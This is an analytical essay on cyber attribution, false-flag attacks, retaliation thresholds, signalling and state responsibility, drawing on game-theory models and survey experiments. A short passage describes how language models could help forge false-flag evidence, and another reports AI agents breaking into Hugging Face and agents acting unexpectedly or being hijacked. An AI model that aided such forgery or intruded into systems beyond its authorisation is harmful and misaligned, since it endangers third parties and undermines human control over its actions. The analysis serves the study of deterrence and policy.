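Cold War nuclear strategists worried about "catalytic war", in which a third country sets off a war between the superpowers. Herman Kahn discussed the danger in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). A small nuclear power might, for example, fire a missile at one superpower, hoping it would blame the other. Few countries could have done this, and a single missile would have been an odd way for a superpower to start a war. Many more countries can stage a computer intrusion that looks like a rival's.

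Edwards and colleagues examine when a mischievous third party could end a peace between two states, A and B. B must be sure enough to blame A for the third party's attack, and A must then have reason to attack B in return. If there is a 50 per cent chance that B blames A, and a 40 per cent chance that A then attacks, the provocation starts a conflict 20 per cent of the time. An accident could also start one. In 1998, an American strike team went to Abu Dhabi because of a mistake that involved no forgery.

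Their model leaves out two considerations. A knows it is innocent, so it may see B's reprisal as an unprovoked attack and respond more harshly. But both states would lose from a war that serves a third party, which gives them reason to talk before acting. A provocateur therefore does best against rivals who distrust each other and think they must respond at once.

A victim can avoid having to identify the attacker by holding a government responsible for every attack from its territory. Israel took this position towards Hamas in 2008 after another group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, fired rockets from Gaza. Edwards and colleagues (2017) judged that Hamas had usually restrained the group. Such a policy works only if the government can control the attackers, who could otherwise start a conflict whenever they like.

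A provocateur can sometimes escalate a conflict without a disguise. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström model two countries that each choose between hawkish and dovish behaviour without knowing how hostile the other is. An extremist who knows more about one of them can send a public message, such as a provocative act. If each country prefers to be hawkish when it expects the other to be, a hawkish extremist can make both more aggressive by leading each to expect aggression from the other. If each would rather back down in the face of aggression, a hawkish extremist cannot do this. Both countries know who sent the message, so better attribution would not stop this kind of provocation.

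### Claiming to have been framed

A guilty state can benefit from the possibility of false flags even when nobody has forged anything. Suppose an ally thinks a state is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and investigators then find evidence that would turn up 90 per cent of the time if the state were guilty. If the ally thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody would have framed an innocent state with the same evidence, it should now be 90 per cent sure of guilt. If it puts the chance of framing at 40 per cent, it should be only 69 per cent sure. The accused state can therefore weaken the case against it by persuading others that framing is common, without having to show that anyone framed it.

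The ally learns nothing from a denial, because innocent states deny attacks too. Dawn reported in 2020 that Moscow had repeatedly denied the Olympic attacks. Talos warned that premature accusations make denial easier, since a guilty government can cite researchers who blamed somebody else. Because a very close match can be a sign of forgery, as it was with the Rich header, a culprit can also leave its own traces and claim they are too obvious to be real.

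A reputation for hacking can therefore help the state that has it. In the example with M, evidence pointing to A is right 75 per cent of the time, down from 96 per cent without the forgeries. In 2009 researchers uncovered GhostNet, a spying operation against governments and companies around the world, and traced it to China. They blamed nobody outright in their report and allowed that another state might have been working from inside China to mislead observers. Baliga and colleagues think that fear of false flags is a key reason the United States so rarely retaliates for attacks traced to China. It may be one reason, but fear of escalation and the lack of a suitable response would produce the same restraint.

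### What limits false flags, and what AI would change

An attacker gains from adding a disguise when

penalty × chance of punishment without it > (penalty + extra penalty for forgery) × chance of punishment with it + cost of forging + value of lost credit

Suppose that an attacker's penalty is 100 and that imitating another state cuts the chance of punishment from 40 to 25 per cent. Exposure would raise the penalty to 120, because the imitated state would be angry too. The disguise therefore lowers the expected penalty from 40 to 30, which makes it worthwhile if the effort of forging it amounts to 2 on the same scale, but not if it amounts to 15.

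False flags are difficult largely because they take skill. "A successful false flag operation requires more skill than people assume," Lewis told The Cipher Brief. A language model could write the Russian comments that North Korea's hackers got wrong. Software could also check that a forged header matched the rest of the file, and would be less likely to forget than a hurried programmer. These tools could plausibly reduce the skill needed, but the imitations in *Synthetic APTs* were too generic to show that AI can fool experienced analysts. Copying Turla would also mean breaking into another spy service's servers. Better hacking agents would reduce the work involved, but it would still be difficult.

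AI would do less to ease the other limits. Intercepted conversations would still be hard to fake, and an exposed forger would still face two angry governments. A disguise also gives up the credit for the attack. Revenge is less effective if nobody knows who took it, which may have mattered to Russia if it attacked the Olympics over the doping ban. In the example, an attacker that valued the credit at 10 would again do better without a disguise, however easy forging became.

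Easier forgery would also make it harder to get a rival punished, because defenders would learn to distrust the evidence. Suppose that AI lets M attack 30 times a year instead of ten, while A and B attack as often as before. Evidence pointing to A would then be right only 52 per cent of the time, and evidence pointing to B 40 per cent. M would be responsible for 45 per cent of the attacks in each group. A defender that needs to be 60 per cent sure would punish nobody, so M could no longer get A punished, but all three could attack without being punished.

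## How sure a victim must be before retaliating

Whether forged evidence gets anyone punished depends on how much doubt the victim is willing to accept. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, the victim retaliates when its confidence in a suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − y. An equivalent form of this rule makes it easier to see what moves the threshold:

retaliation threshold = loss if the suspect is innocent ÷ (gain if the suspect is guilty + loss if the suspect is innocent)

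If a victim gains 6 units by hitting the culprit and loses 6 by hitting an innocent state, it needs to be more than 50 per cent sure who attacked before it retaliates. If it would lose 54 by hitting an innocent state, it needs to be more than 90 per cent sure.

Retaliation cannot undo the damage, so a severe attack reduces the certainty a victim needs only if it makes hitting the culprit more valuable, for instance because the attack is still going on. A harsher response usually requires more certainty, since it increases the harm from a mistake more than the benefit of hitting the culprit. A government should also want better evidence against an ally or a nuclear power than against a weak state with which it is already on bad terms, because striking an innocent ally could wreck the alliance and striking an innocent nuclear power could start a war.

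### The choice of weapon

Baliga and colleagues also let the victim choose between weapons. The figures below are invented.

| Response | Gain if the suspect is guilty | Loss if the suspect is innocent | Threshold | Harm to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on a few officials | 4 | 1 | 20% | 20 |
| A cyberattack that closes a port | 6 | 6 | 50% | 100 |
| An air strike on a military base | 7 | 16 | 70% | 300 |

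The victim picks the response with the best average result, which is often milder than the harshest one it could justify. At 60 per cent confidence, closing the port gains it an average of 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6, or 1.2 units, while sanctions gain it 2. It prefers closing the port to sanctions only when its confidence is above 71 per cent, and an air strike to closing the port only above 91 per cent. The next table shows how much harm a suspect suffers when the victim has different options.

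| Victim's confidence | Can only close the port | Can also impose sanctions | Can also launch an air strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 60% | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 80% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 95% | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Adding the air strike doesn't reduce the harm in any row, because the victim uses it only in place of something milder. Baliga and colleagues prove that a more destructive weapon therefore never leads any suspect to attack more. Adding sanctions lets the victim respond at 30 per cent confidence, but at 60 per cent the victim would impose them instead of closing the port, which attackers feared more. A suspect whose attacks usually leave the victim 60 per cent sure would then attack more often, until the victim grew suspicious enough to go back to closing the port. The victim might do better to rule out sanctions in advance.

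American policy has moved towards harsher options. In 2011 the Obama administration reserved the right to answer cyberattacks with "all necessary means", including military ones. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review allowed the United States to use nuclear weapons first after a devastating non-nuclear attack, which could include a cyberattack. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat with direct military force.

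Baliga and colleagues see some support for the spirit of the nuclear review in their result, but acknowledge that their model leaves out the danger of making first use seem normal. The model also ends with the reprisal, so a guilty state never strikes back in it. A weapon deters only if the victim would sometimes choose to use it, so adding a nuclear option changes nothing if no cyberattack could make a nuclear reply worthwhile.

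The warning about mild weapons applies best to governments that would otherwise respond harshly, but victims of cyberattacks have more often done nothing. For these victims, sanctions and indictments mostly belong in the first row of the table, where they add to deterrence.

### Binding oneself in advance

A victim that decides case by case can no longer affect whether the attack happens. If it commits itself to a policy beforehand, it can also count the attacks that the policy will prevent. In the model, this changes the rule for retaliating against attacker i after signal s to

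confidence in i + bonus > 1 − yᵢ

bonus = chance that i gets an opportunity × fᵢ × (P(s | i attacks) − P(s | no attack)) × loss from an attack ÷ P(s)

Here fᵢ measures how many of adversary i's opportunities to attack are worth only about as much to it as the risk of punishment, so that slightly more retaliation would deter it. The bonus is largest when the evidence is much more likely after an attack than without one, attacks do a lot of damage, and fᵢ is high. An adversary that would attack regardless of what the victim did has an fᵢ close to zero, so the formula favours extra retaliation against the most deterrable adversary rather than the most aggressive one.

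Baliga and colleagues show that the bonus does not always favour retaliating more after every alarm. In their example, a single suspect gets an opportunity to attack in half of all periods. Half of these opportunities are worth a quarter of the penalty for being caught, and the rest are worth as much as the penalty. A clear alarm follows half of all attacks and a sixth of quiet periods. An ambiguous alarm follows a third of attacks and a third of quiet periods, so it is no evidence of an attack. Depending on circumstances, the victim must be either 40 or 80 per cent sure before retaliating, with equal probability.

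| Over 72 periods | Victim decides case by case | Victim commits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 36 | 18 |
| Confidence after a clear alarm | 75% | 50% |
| Chance of retaliation after a clear alarm | 50% | 75% |
| Confidence after an ambiguous alarm | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of retaliation after an ambiguous alarm | 50% | 0% |
| Reprisals | 24 | 13.5 |
| Mistaken reprisals | 9 | 6.75 |

An attack raises the probability of a clear alarm by about 33 percentage points. If the victim retaliates after half of these alarms, attacking raises the suspect's chance of punishment by only about 17 points, and the suspect attacks at every opportunity. If the victim retaliates after three-quarters of them, attacking raises that chance by about 25 points, just enough to deter the less valuable attacks. Retaliating after ambiguous alarms doesn't deter anyone, and those alarms are more often false once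 attacks are rarer.

Commitment to a retaliation policy halves the number of attacks here and nearly halves the number of reprisals. But half of the remaining reprisals hit an innocent suspect, compared with three in eight without commitment. The victim must also sometimes strike when it is only 50 per cent sure, even though it would prefer to be 80 per cent sure. Because it would rather not strike at that point, the policy works only if the victim is unable to back out.

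More generally, Baliga and colleagues show that a victim who can commit to a policy in advance should add retaliation after the more informative of two comparable signals. They use this result to argue against the proposal in Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's *Cyber War* (2010) to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack that comes from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who attacked, and retaliating more aggressively on that basis would punish more innocent states.

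### Who may act without asking

A government can try to bind itself by publishing a doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it. It can also pre-delegate retaliation, authorising commanders to act without asking political leaders each time. In 2018 the United States let the head of its Cyber Command take many decisions about cyber retaliation with minimal consultation.

A commander who has been authorized in advance to retaliate, but is free to choose, can hold back just as a president can. Pre-delegation therefore creates a commitment only if the instructions specify what evidence calls for what response. Adversaries also have to know roughly what the instructions are, or the policy will not deter them.

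In the model, retaliation should be most automatic when the evidence is strongest. Strong evidence often takes time to gather, which weakens the usual argument for pre-delegation, that it allows a faster response. In 1998, a commander with standing orders to retaliate at once might have struck Iraq before anyone traced the intrusions to the three teenagers.

*Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) describes a White House memorandum from August that will let vetted companies carry out specified surveillance of foreign criminal organisations. This widens the range of who may operate against foreign hackers, but it does not delegate the decision to retaliate in advance, because the government must approve every operation in writing.

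Baldoni argues that governments should authorise some defensive steps in advance because AI agents act too fast for case-by-case approval. A provider could suspend an agent or cut off its access, and a defensive agent could block connections or isolate a system. Entering another country's networks would still need government approval. This division fits the retaliation rule well because blocking an innocent connection does little harm and is easy to reverse, so a defender can do it on weak evidence. The defender also doesn't need to know who sent the traffic.

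Baldoni also points out that investigators who traced an attack by an AI agent to a state would still need to know whether somebody had ordered the harmful action, the agent had taken it unexpectedly, or a third party had hijacked the agent. A commander with orders to retaliate within minutes could not find that out.

### What a state must prove

In its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out when a state is responsible for an act. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as a military hacking unit. Article 8 extends this to the conduct of private groups that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

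The test for control is demanding. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state could finance, organise and equip a group, select its targets and plan its operations without being responsible for everything the group did. To be responsible, the state had to have "effective control" of the operation in question. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that the Commission adopted this test in its commentary rather than the looser "overall control" test that the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal used in the *Tadić* case in 1999.

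When Chinese officials used the hacking contractor QTFY's platform themselves, their intrusions were legally acts of the Chinese state. If QTFY's own staff broke into a network, a victim would have to show that the state had instructed them or controlled that operation to hold it legally responsible. Proof that the company later sold the results to a ministry would not be enough. A strategist would care much less about this distinction, because threatening the ministry could stop both kinds of intrusion.

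There is no agreed standard for how strong the evidence must be. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, gives no percentage. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), the manual treats the mere fact that an operation came from government infrastructure as "usually insufficient evidence" against that government. The experts expected states to act as a reasonable state would in the same circumstances, which leaves much room for disagreement.

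A court may judge years later whether a victim had enough evidence to retaliate. In April 1988 a mine in the Persian Gulf damaged an American frigate, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms four days later. Mines found nearby had Iranian serial numbers. In 2003 the International Court of Justice called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and did not accept the American claim of self-defence.

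The consequences of a mistake depend on the response. A state may expel diplomats for any reason, so it needs no proof. A countermeasure, such as disrupting the culprit's computers, would normally be unlawful and so needs a legal justification. Under the Commission's articles, countermeasures may not involve force, must be proportionate, and must aim to make the culprit stop or make amends. The victim must normally call on the culprit to do so first. An honest belief that it has identified the right state is no defence if the victim is wrong. According to the Commission's commentary, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk and may be responsible for its own wrongful conduct if it has misjudged.

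These rules make hitting an innocent state worse for the victim, so the victim must be surer of the culprit before making any response that would otherwise be illegal. They also conflict with the best policy in the commitment example. A government that carried out reprisals knowing that half would hit an innocent party could not easily call that reasonable, even if the policy prevented many attacks. A countermeasure meant only to punish is also unlawful, even when the victim has identified the culprit correctly.

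### When an AI system does the work

Nayak and colleagues point out that, under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's conduct whether a person or an AI agent carried out each step. They propose treaty language to make this explicit. A state that authorised an autonomous cyber weapon would be responsible for the harm the weapon did within the limits of its authorisation, even if no human chose the target. The state could escape responsibility only by showing both that it had kept enough control over the system and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits.

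The proposal would put the burden of proof on the state that has the records, which would help a victim who had already identified that state. It wouldn't help the victim identify the state, and Nayak and colleagues leave the standard for attribution open. They measure control with a score whose weights they call illustrative, so governments could argue about the weights too.

Malik and colleagues, who include several members of the same group, divide attribution into three levels: whose system acted, who deployed it, and which commander authorised it and knew or should have known what it would do. For the first level, they suggest requiring several independent technical clues that point to the same state, none of which would be enough alone. They judge that the case against Russia over NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, meets this standard. But no public record shows who authorised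 the program to spread beyond Ukraine.

They would also require governments to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber operation. This could restrain a democracy that carries out such attacks, but the attacker would keep the records, so a victim deciding whether to retaliate will rarely have them. To punish a state, the victim mainly needs the first level. The higher levels matter more for prosecuting commanders.

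Neither proposal covers a private company's agents acting without a state's instructions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not organs of the United States, and no government had sent them. A foreign victim of a similar intrusion might be certain that it came from an American company and still have no state attack to retaliate against.

### How sure the public wants to be

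Elected leaders also have to consider what their voters will support. Researchers have studied this with survey experiments, randomly varying the details of an imaginary attack and comparing people's answers.

*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (Jardine, Porter and Shandler, 2024) used a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose between scenarios that differ in several ways at once and researchers use the many choices to estimate how much each feature matters. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), the 2,025 American respondents might compare an attack that intelligence agencies were 70 per cent sure came from China with one they were 40 per cent sure came from the United Kingdom. The scenarios also specified a form of retaliation and the risk of escalation.

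Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell, and it fell more when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival. Georgia Tech reports that this difference mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

Treating allies differently could be a mistake or good sense. If intelligence agencies are 40 per cent sure that Britain is guilty, that estimate should already reflect how rarely Britain attacks the United States. A respondent who lowers the figure again for the same reason counts it twice. But a mistaken attack on Britain would do the United States more harm than one on China, at least diplomatically, which would justify a higher threshold for retaliating. The experiment doesn't show which reason respondents had in mind.

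Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied whether an attack was physical or digital, how much harm it did, and how certain and how quick the attribution was. Support for retaliation was high throughout, but uncertain or late attribution reduced it for both physical attacks and cyberattacks. The scale of the harm made no clear difference.

Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, however, found that harm does matter. In their survey experiment, described in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), Americans chose harsher retaliation as the harm increased, though not linearly, and were harshest when people had died. These conflicting results may be compatible if severe harm affects how harshly people want to retaliate more than whether they want to retaliate. Under the retaliation rule, past harm should affect neither, unless it made respondents value revenge more.

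### When the sponsor is known but denies it

A victim may be sure who sponsored an attack and still hesitate to retaliate. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, studied this with 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and the attack was either cyber or armed. The cadets could respond with an armed attack, a cyberattack or sanctions against either a state or insurgents. They could also denounce the attack or do nothing.

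When the Iranian army was responsible, 27 per cent of cadets chose an armed attack on Iran. When Iranian-sponsored insurgents were responsible, only 7 per cent did, although 71 per cent of the cadets in that group thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. After accounting for the cadets' backgrounds and opinions, Sukin and Hedgecock estimate that using sponsored insurgents instead of the army made a cadet 32 percentage points less likely to choose a cyber or armed attack on a state. When the insurgents had no named sponsor, 72 per cent of cadets chose to retaliate against the insurgents and 8 per cent against the state they thought most likely to be behind them.

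Deniable attacks nevertheless led to more escalation, which Sukin and Hedgecock define to include answering a cyberattack with armed force or a proxy's attack by hitting its sponsor. About 41 per cent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5 per cent after an armed one. The definition explains part of this gap, but not all of it, because it gave cadets fewer ways to escalate after an armed attack. Among those who read about sponsored insurgents, 54 per cent escalated after a cyberattack and 9 per cent after an armed attack, whereas choosing at random would have produced rates of 43 and 29 per cent.

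The cadets will soon be junior officers, but they will not decide whether the United States attacks Iran. They are also more hawkish than civilians, according to earlier research that Sukin and Hedgecock cite. The scenario always involved casualties, so it provides little evidence about responses to the theft of files.

A public denial may reduce support for escalation among the victim's citizens even when it is an obvious lie. *Denying the Obvious* reports survey experiments in which denials significantly reduced this support. An earlier experiment by Costantino Pischedda and Andrew Cheon found no significant effect, so the effect of denials is less well established than that of uncertainty.

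### Where the thresholds diverge

Using a proxy protects a sponsor in both law and public opinion. A victim may know that a state funds a group and chooses its targets, but be unable to prove that the state had effective control of a particular operation. The cadets' choices suggest that even people with military training would mostly retaliate against the group in that situation, not the state. But hitting a proxy does its sponsor little harm, so the response that is easiest to justify may not do much to deter the next attack.

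Collecting enough evidence to legally justify a countermeasure may take months, and by then public support for retaliating may have faded. In the model, a late reprisal deters as well as an early one if the attacker expects it and minds it as much. A government that wants to retaliate late might therefore need to commit itself before voters lose interest.

Forgers have most reason to frame a victim's rivals, and voters also seem to give rivals less benefit of the doubt, even when they know how sure the intelligence agencies are. The law sets no lower standard of proof for rivals, and in the model a suspect's bad reputation counts only as part of the victim's overall confidence. Public distrust of a rival can therefore let someone provoke a reprisal against it with a weaker forgery.

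## Threats, public blame and silence as signals

A victim's willingness to retaliate deters only attackers who know about it. Governments therefore boast of their hacking abilities before an attack, and afterwards they accuse the culprit or deliberately stay silent. This is all signalling, which means acting or speaking to change what another party believes about one's abilities or intentions. Attackers have to think about signals too, because an attacker that hides its identity completely will struggle to use the attack to press a demand.

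### Claims of strength that nobody can check

Demonstrating a cyber weapon would make it useless, so governments rely on announcements. France, for example, declared in its 2019 military cyber strategy that it was ready to use cyber weapons offensively in operations abroad. Governments give up nothing by making such statements, and nobody can check them, so game theorists call them cheap talk. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) ask in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* whether cheap talk can still deter. Their signalling model, a game with one attacker and one defender, is an early version of the one they published in 2022.

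1. Chance makes the defender strong, with probability γ, or weak. Only the defender knows which.
2. The defender announces that it is strong or that it is weak. It can lie at no cost.
3. The attacker hears the announcement and decides whether to attack.
4. An alarm sounds with probability π₁ if there was an attack and with the lower probability π₂ if there was none.
5. The defender decides whether to retaliate.

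If an attack occurs, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1. Retaliation hurts a guilty attacker more if the defender is strong, and it also hurts a potential attacker that did not attack. The defender recovers part of its loss by striking a guilty attacker, and recovers more if it is strong, but it incurs a further loss if it strikes an innocent one. With only one possible attacker, the defender can suffer false alarms and detection failures but not misidentification.

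Welburn and colleagues prove that the defender cannot always tell the truth in equilibrium. If the attacker believed every announcement, one type of defender would gain by lying, for instance a weak one by claiming to be strong. There is always an equilibrium in which the announcements carry no information and the attacker ignores them. Under some conditions there is also a partly informative equilibrium, in which strong defenders always claim to be strong and weak ones sometimes do too, so only an admission of weakness is certain to be true.

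The table shows their two numerical examples. The rates after each announcement follow from their formulas.

| How often the attacker attacks | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| If it ignores announcements | 77% | 26% |
| After the defender claims to be strong | 87% | 96% |
| After the defender admits to being weak | 41% | 31% |
| Overall, when announcements are partly informative | 72% | 73% |

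In the first example, the announcements reduce attacks and leave the defender better off, but only the admissions of weakness deter the attacker, which attacks more often after a boast than after an admission. A defender that has claimed to be strong retaliates every time, with or without an alarm, so the attacker cannot avoid retaliation by holding back. A defender that has admitted weakness retaliates only after an alarm, which gives the attacker a reason not to attack.

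In the second example, the announcements nearly triple the number of attacks, yet the defender's average loss falls slightly, from 0.260 to 0.249. Half of all quiet periods set off a false alarm, so when the attacker ignores announcements, 60 per cent of a strong defender's reprisals hit an innocent party. After a boast, attacks are so common that 96 per cent of reprisals are deserved, and each of these recovers nine-tenths of the damage for a strong defender. Its average loss falls from 0.26 to 0.12, while a weak defender's rises from 0.26 to 0.31. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence", which the abstract of the published version describes as luring the attacker to attack more.

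This result is a poor guide to policy. It holds only if retaliation undoes most of the harm, which might be possible while an attack is still under way but not after personnel files have been stolen. It also requires the defender to strike without any sign of an attack, which few governments would do. The more important results are that the attacker can never fully trust a boast and that attacks never stop altogether, because a defender that was never attacked would stop retaliating.

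The Stimson Center (2025), an American think tank, considers cyber deterrence mainly a matter of political resolve and urges states to signal more clearly. If words alone are as weak a signal as the model suggests, clearer wording will not do much by itself. Welburn and colleagues propose studying signals that require the sender to give something up instead. For example, a defender with a stock of single-use cyber weapons might use up a few just to show that it has them.

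### When to blame and when to keep quiet

After an attack, the victim must decide whether to accuse anyone. In Edwards and colleagues' blame game, player A decides whether to attack player B, and B then decides whether to blame A. Blame can include a counterattack.

A is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, because B can hit back or because A's diplomatic position is shaky. B is "knowledgeable" if it knows whether blame would hurt A. If B is not knowledgeable, it either cannot convincingly trace the attack to A or cannot tell whether A is vulnerable. When A attacks, A gains G and B loses L. The table shows what B's response adds to these payoffs.

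| B's response | If A is vulnerable | If A is not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| A knowledgeable B blames A | B gains g, A loses l | B loses c |
| An unsure B blames A | B gains g, A loses l | B loses C |
| A knowledgeable B stays silent | B loses N | B loses N |
| An unsure B stays silent | B loses n | B loses n |

A victim looks powerless when it blames an attacker that is unaffected by the accusation, and more so if it had little evidence. The loss from blaming with little evidence (C) is therefore at least as large as the loss with stronger evidence (c). Silence brings public criticism, and more of it if the government knows who attacked, so the loss from silence is at least as large when the government knows (N) as when it doesn't (n).

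Let v be the probability that an unsure B assigns to A's being vulnerable. Blaming brings B an average of vg − (1 − v)C, and silence brings it −n. Blaming is better when

v > (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

Suppose that B's payoff is −10 from an ineffective accusation, −2 from silence and 6 from an effective accusation. The threshold is then 8/16, so B blames A if it thinks A is more than 50 per cent likely to be vulnerable. If public outcry lowers the payoff from silence to −6, the threshold falls to 4/16, or 25 per cent. A government that thinks A is 30 per cent likely to be vulnerable would now make the accusation, even though it thinks the accusation has a 70 per cent chance of failing.

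The game has three possible outcomes:

- **No attack.** A is vulnerable, would lose more from blame than it would gain by attacking, and thinks blame likely enough.
- **An attack without blame.** This happens when a knowledgeable B finds that accusing an invulnerable A would cost more than silence, or when an unsure B is below its threshold and A is either invulnerable or not worried that B knows more.
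- **An attack with blame.** A expects the accusation and attacks anyway, because blame cannot hurt it or because the attack is worth more than the blame costs.

A vulnerable attacker is "worried" when the chance that B is knowledgeable exceeds G/l, the attacker's gain from the attack divided by its loss from being blamed. If it would gain 3 from an attack and lose 10 if blamed, it holds back once that chance exceeds 30 per cent. Outcry can help deter vulnerable attackers because it makes an unsure government readier to accuse them. It does not deter attackers that blame cannot hurt.

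Edwards and colleagues use the game to explain several cases in which the victim of an attack stayed silent. For example, after Israel destroyed an unfinished Syrian nuclear plant, Syria accused nobody and at first did not admit that anything had been attacked. Syria could not punish Israel, and an accusation would have drawn attention to that. The United States did blame Russia for the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee as public pressure grew, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

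These explanations are easy to construct afterwards, since nobody measured the costs and beliefs beforehand. For instance, Edwards and colleagues suggest that Iran was slow to blame anyone for Stuxnet because it thought the attackers were invulnerable. But for much of the delay, Iran did not know it had been attacked.

### Two ways for better attribution to disappoint

Edwards and colleagues think that better attribution rarely helps, because knowing the culprit makes silence more harmful to the victim but does not hurt an invulnerable attacker. An accusation may not help either. Robert Axelrod, one of the game's creators, explained in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Axelrod on "the blame game" for measuring cyber attack response* (2017) that after an accusation "your own people would expect you to do something", and there may be nothing to do.

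How often this matters depends on who the attackers are. In the figures above, an unsure victim loses 2 by staying silent. Suppose that a knowledgeable victim would lose 5 by staying silent and 7 by making an ineffective accusation. If the attacker is invulnerable, finding this out leaves the victim 3 worse off, because it stays silent and loses 5 instead of 2. If the attacker is vulnerable, finding out leaves the victim 8 better off, because it gains 6 from blame instead of losing 2 by staying silent. Investigating is therefore worthwhile if at least 3 in 11 attackers (about 27 per cent) are vulnerable, even before counting any attacks that it deters. The word "rarely" fits a victim whose attackers are mostly invulnerable.

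Better evidence can also do harm in the many-suspect model of Baliga and colleagues, but for a different reason. When it leaves the remaining cases too doubtful to act on, suspects attack more. In the blame game, better evidence can harm a victim even if nobody attacks more often.

Baliga and colleagues recommend committing in advance to retaliate on suitable evidence, but this won't deter an attacker that no available penalty can hurt. For such attackers, Edwards and colleagues recommend finding a penalty that does hurt, or reducing what the attacker gains. Where neither is possible, they suggest limiting the damage by calming public outcry. The United States was in this position after North Korean hackers leaked Sony's emails in 2014. It knew the culprit but had no comparable target to hit in North Korea, so it settled for an accusation and largely symbolic sanctions.

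### Anonymous attackers and their demands

An attacker that wants something from its victim has a reason to reveal itself. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, distinguish two kinds of secrecy. Hackers nearly always have to hide an operation while they prepare and carry it out, or the victim will block it, but whether to admit responsibility afterwards is a political choice.

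An attacker that spies or steals gains nothing by admitting it and may lose access to the victim's network. The same is true of an attacker that only wants to influence events. In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, Perkoski said that Russia had little to gain by claiming its interference in the 2016 election, and that doubt about its role made it harder for the United States to respond forcefully. But a state that threatens further attacks unless the victim changes its policy has to show that it can carry them out, and claiming an earlier attack is one way to do so.

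An attacker that identifies itself is more likely to win concessions but also more likely to suffer a reprisal. Suppose that a concession is worth 50 to the attacker and a reprisal would do it 100 in harm. If it stays anonymous, it wins the concession 4 per cent of the time and suffers a reprisal 5 per cent of the time. If it identifies itself, these chances rise to 30 and 25 per cent. Its expected gain from concessions rises by 13, but its expected harm from reprisals rises by 20, so it stays hidden. If the victim retaliated against a known attacker only 10 per cent of the time, the expected harm would rise by only 5 and the attacker would do better to identify itself. Weak deterrence can therefore encourage attackers to identify themselves as well as to attack more often.

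One way attackers have got around the choice is to tell only the victim, by leaving a signature or sending a private message. Poznansky and Perkoski point out that the victim can then give in without a humiliating public retreat. In the terms of the blame game, the victim's leaders know the culprit but the public does not, so staying silent still does them little harm. Outsiders cannot tell such a victim from one that does not know who attacked it, and nobody knows how often attackers do this.

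Blackmail with stolen material also works anonymously. The group that attacked Sony called itself the Guardians of Peace and demanded that the company cancel *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating Kim Jong-un. Sony could take the threat seriously without knowing who the attackers were, because it could see that they had its files. The threat partly succeeded even though North Korea denied involvement.

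*#SorryNotSorry* (2021) finds that accused states typically neither confirm nor deny responsibility. By remaining a suspect, a state can impress rivals with what it may be able to do while avoiding the escalation that an open admission might cause. It can aim for enough suspicion to frighten a rival but not enough to provoke retaliation, which is difficult because it does not know the rival's threshold for retaliating.

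Unlike states, activist hackers make threats that few people take seriously until they have carried one out. They are also harder to find and punish. Poznansky and Perkoski therefore expect them to be the most willing to claim attacks. The Syrian Electronic Army, for example, put its logo on the websites it broke into.

### Reading sabotage as a message

Parkes (2025), in a policy brief for a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that European governments may have mistaken open signals for covert attacks. The tanker Eagle S cut the Estlink 2 power cable by dragging its anchor across the Baltic seabed, and the bulk carrier Yi Peng 3 damaged data cables the same way. Both were large, slow ships in closely watched waters. Parkes thinks such acts may be meant to show reach and impunity, and suggests that a Chinese ship dragging its anchor through the Baltic could be a reply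 to European naval manoeuvres in the Taiwan Strait.

But tracking data that identifies a ship within hours may not show whether a government gave the order, the crew acted for money, or the crew was careless. An attacker that only wants to do damage might also choose an anchor because it is cheap. Parkes acknowledges that quick detection may instead have forced saboteurs into the open, in which case their visibility would be a sign that deterrence is working.

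Such a message would be a poor way to make demands. If European governments do not know whether China sent it, or whether it concerns Taiwan, Ukraine or trade, they cannot tell what to do to prevent the next one. It could work better as a general warning that cables are easy to cut, which requires no named sender. Parkes' reading would be more convincing with evidence that incidents regularly followed particular European actions, or that officials learned of private messages explaining the incidents, but Parkes offers neither.

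### Why governments name attackers

In the past, victims did not publicly attribute most attacks by states, and many still don't. In *Whodunit in Cyberspace*, Kuehn (2023) treats disclosure as a strategic choice that depends on a government's aims. In *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, Egloff sorts these aims by how long they take to achieve.

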